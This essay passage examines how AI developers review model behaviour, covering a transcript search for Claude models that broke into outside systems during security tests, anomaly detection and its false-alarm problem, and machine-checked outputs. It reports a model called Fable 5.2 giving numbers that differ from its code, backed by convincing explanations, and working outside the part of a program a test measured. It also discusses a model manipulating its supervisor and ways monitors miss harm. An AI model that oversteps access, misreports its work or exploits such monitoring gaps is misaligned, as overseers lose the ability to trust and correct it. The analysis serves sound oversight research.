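Reviewing records of real activity helps only if it covers the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

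Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which a program can detect without understanding the model's intentions. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A mechanical filter like this can cover far more material than people can read, but somebody first has to know which signs to look for. The second stage also relied on one model's judgement of others.

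### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection doesn't even require anyone to specify the fault. The Alignment Research Center's proposal would flag cases where a model reaches its usual output for an unusual reason. In principle, this could catch a harm even if people have no name for its trigger. Simpler versions would flag activations that are far from those in a trusted set of cases.

Either version could miss faults already present in the trusted cases, as well as harm that a model does by ordinary means. If a model has always written persuasive emails and starts using the same skill to manipulate its supervisor, its internal calculations may look much the same as before.

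The detector can also raise too many alarms, because a capable model does new things all the time and most of them are harmless. If the detector flags one harmless action in 1,000 and a company's agents take ten million actions a day, its staff will get 10,000 false alarms a day. The problem would be worse if Kumar and colleagues' fracture hypothesis is right, because a model with many separate mechanisms for one task will often use a rare one for a good reason. To sort these alarms, people would again need concepts they share with the model.

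### Machine-checked outputs

A program can sometimes check an output completely. Proof checkers do this for mathematics, and tests do part of it for software.

Automatic checks can also correct readers who have been misled by a fluent explanation. In attempts that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 reported numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. When peralice read the attempts, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to have a bug. Comparing the reported numbers with the code requires no insight into the model.

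These checks miss anything the requirement leaves out. Suppose a company asks for a program to sort a list and has a machine prove that its output is always in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list every time would pass, because nobody required the output to contain the same items as the input. Real tests have similar gaps. peralice found that, on a programming task with known flaws, Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of its work outside the part of the program that the test measured.

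Better requirements can close such gaps one at a time, but only after somebody has thought of each gap. People can only write requirements using concepts they have, and even then much of what they want from an AI system is hard to state precisely. For example, a program can check that a model's advice to a minister cites real statistics and adds them up correctly, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether the advice subtly steers the minister.
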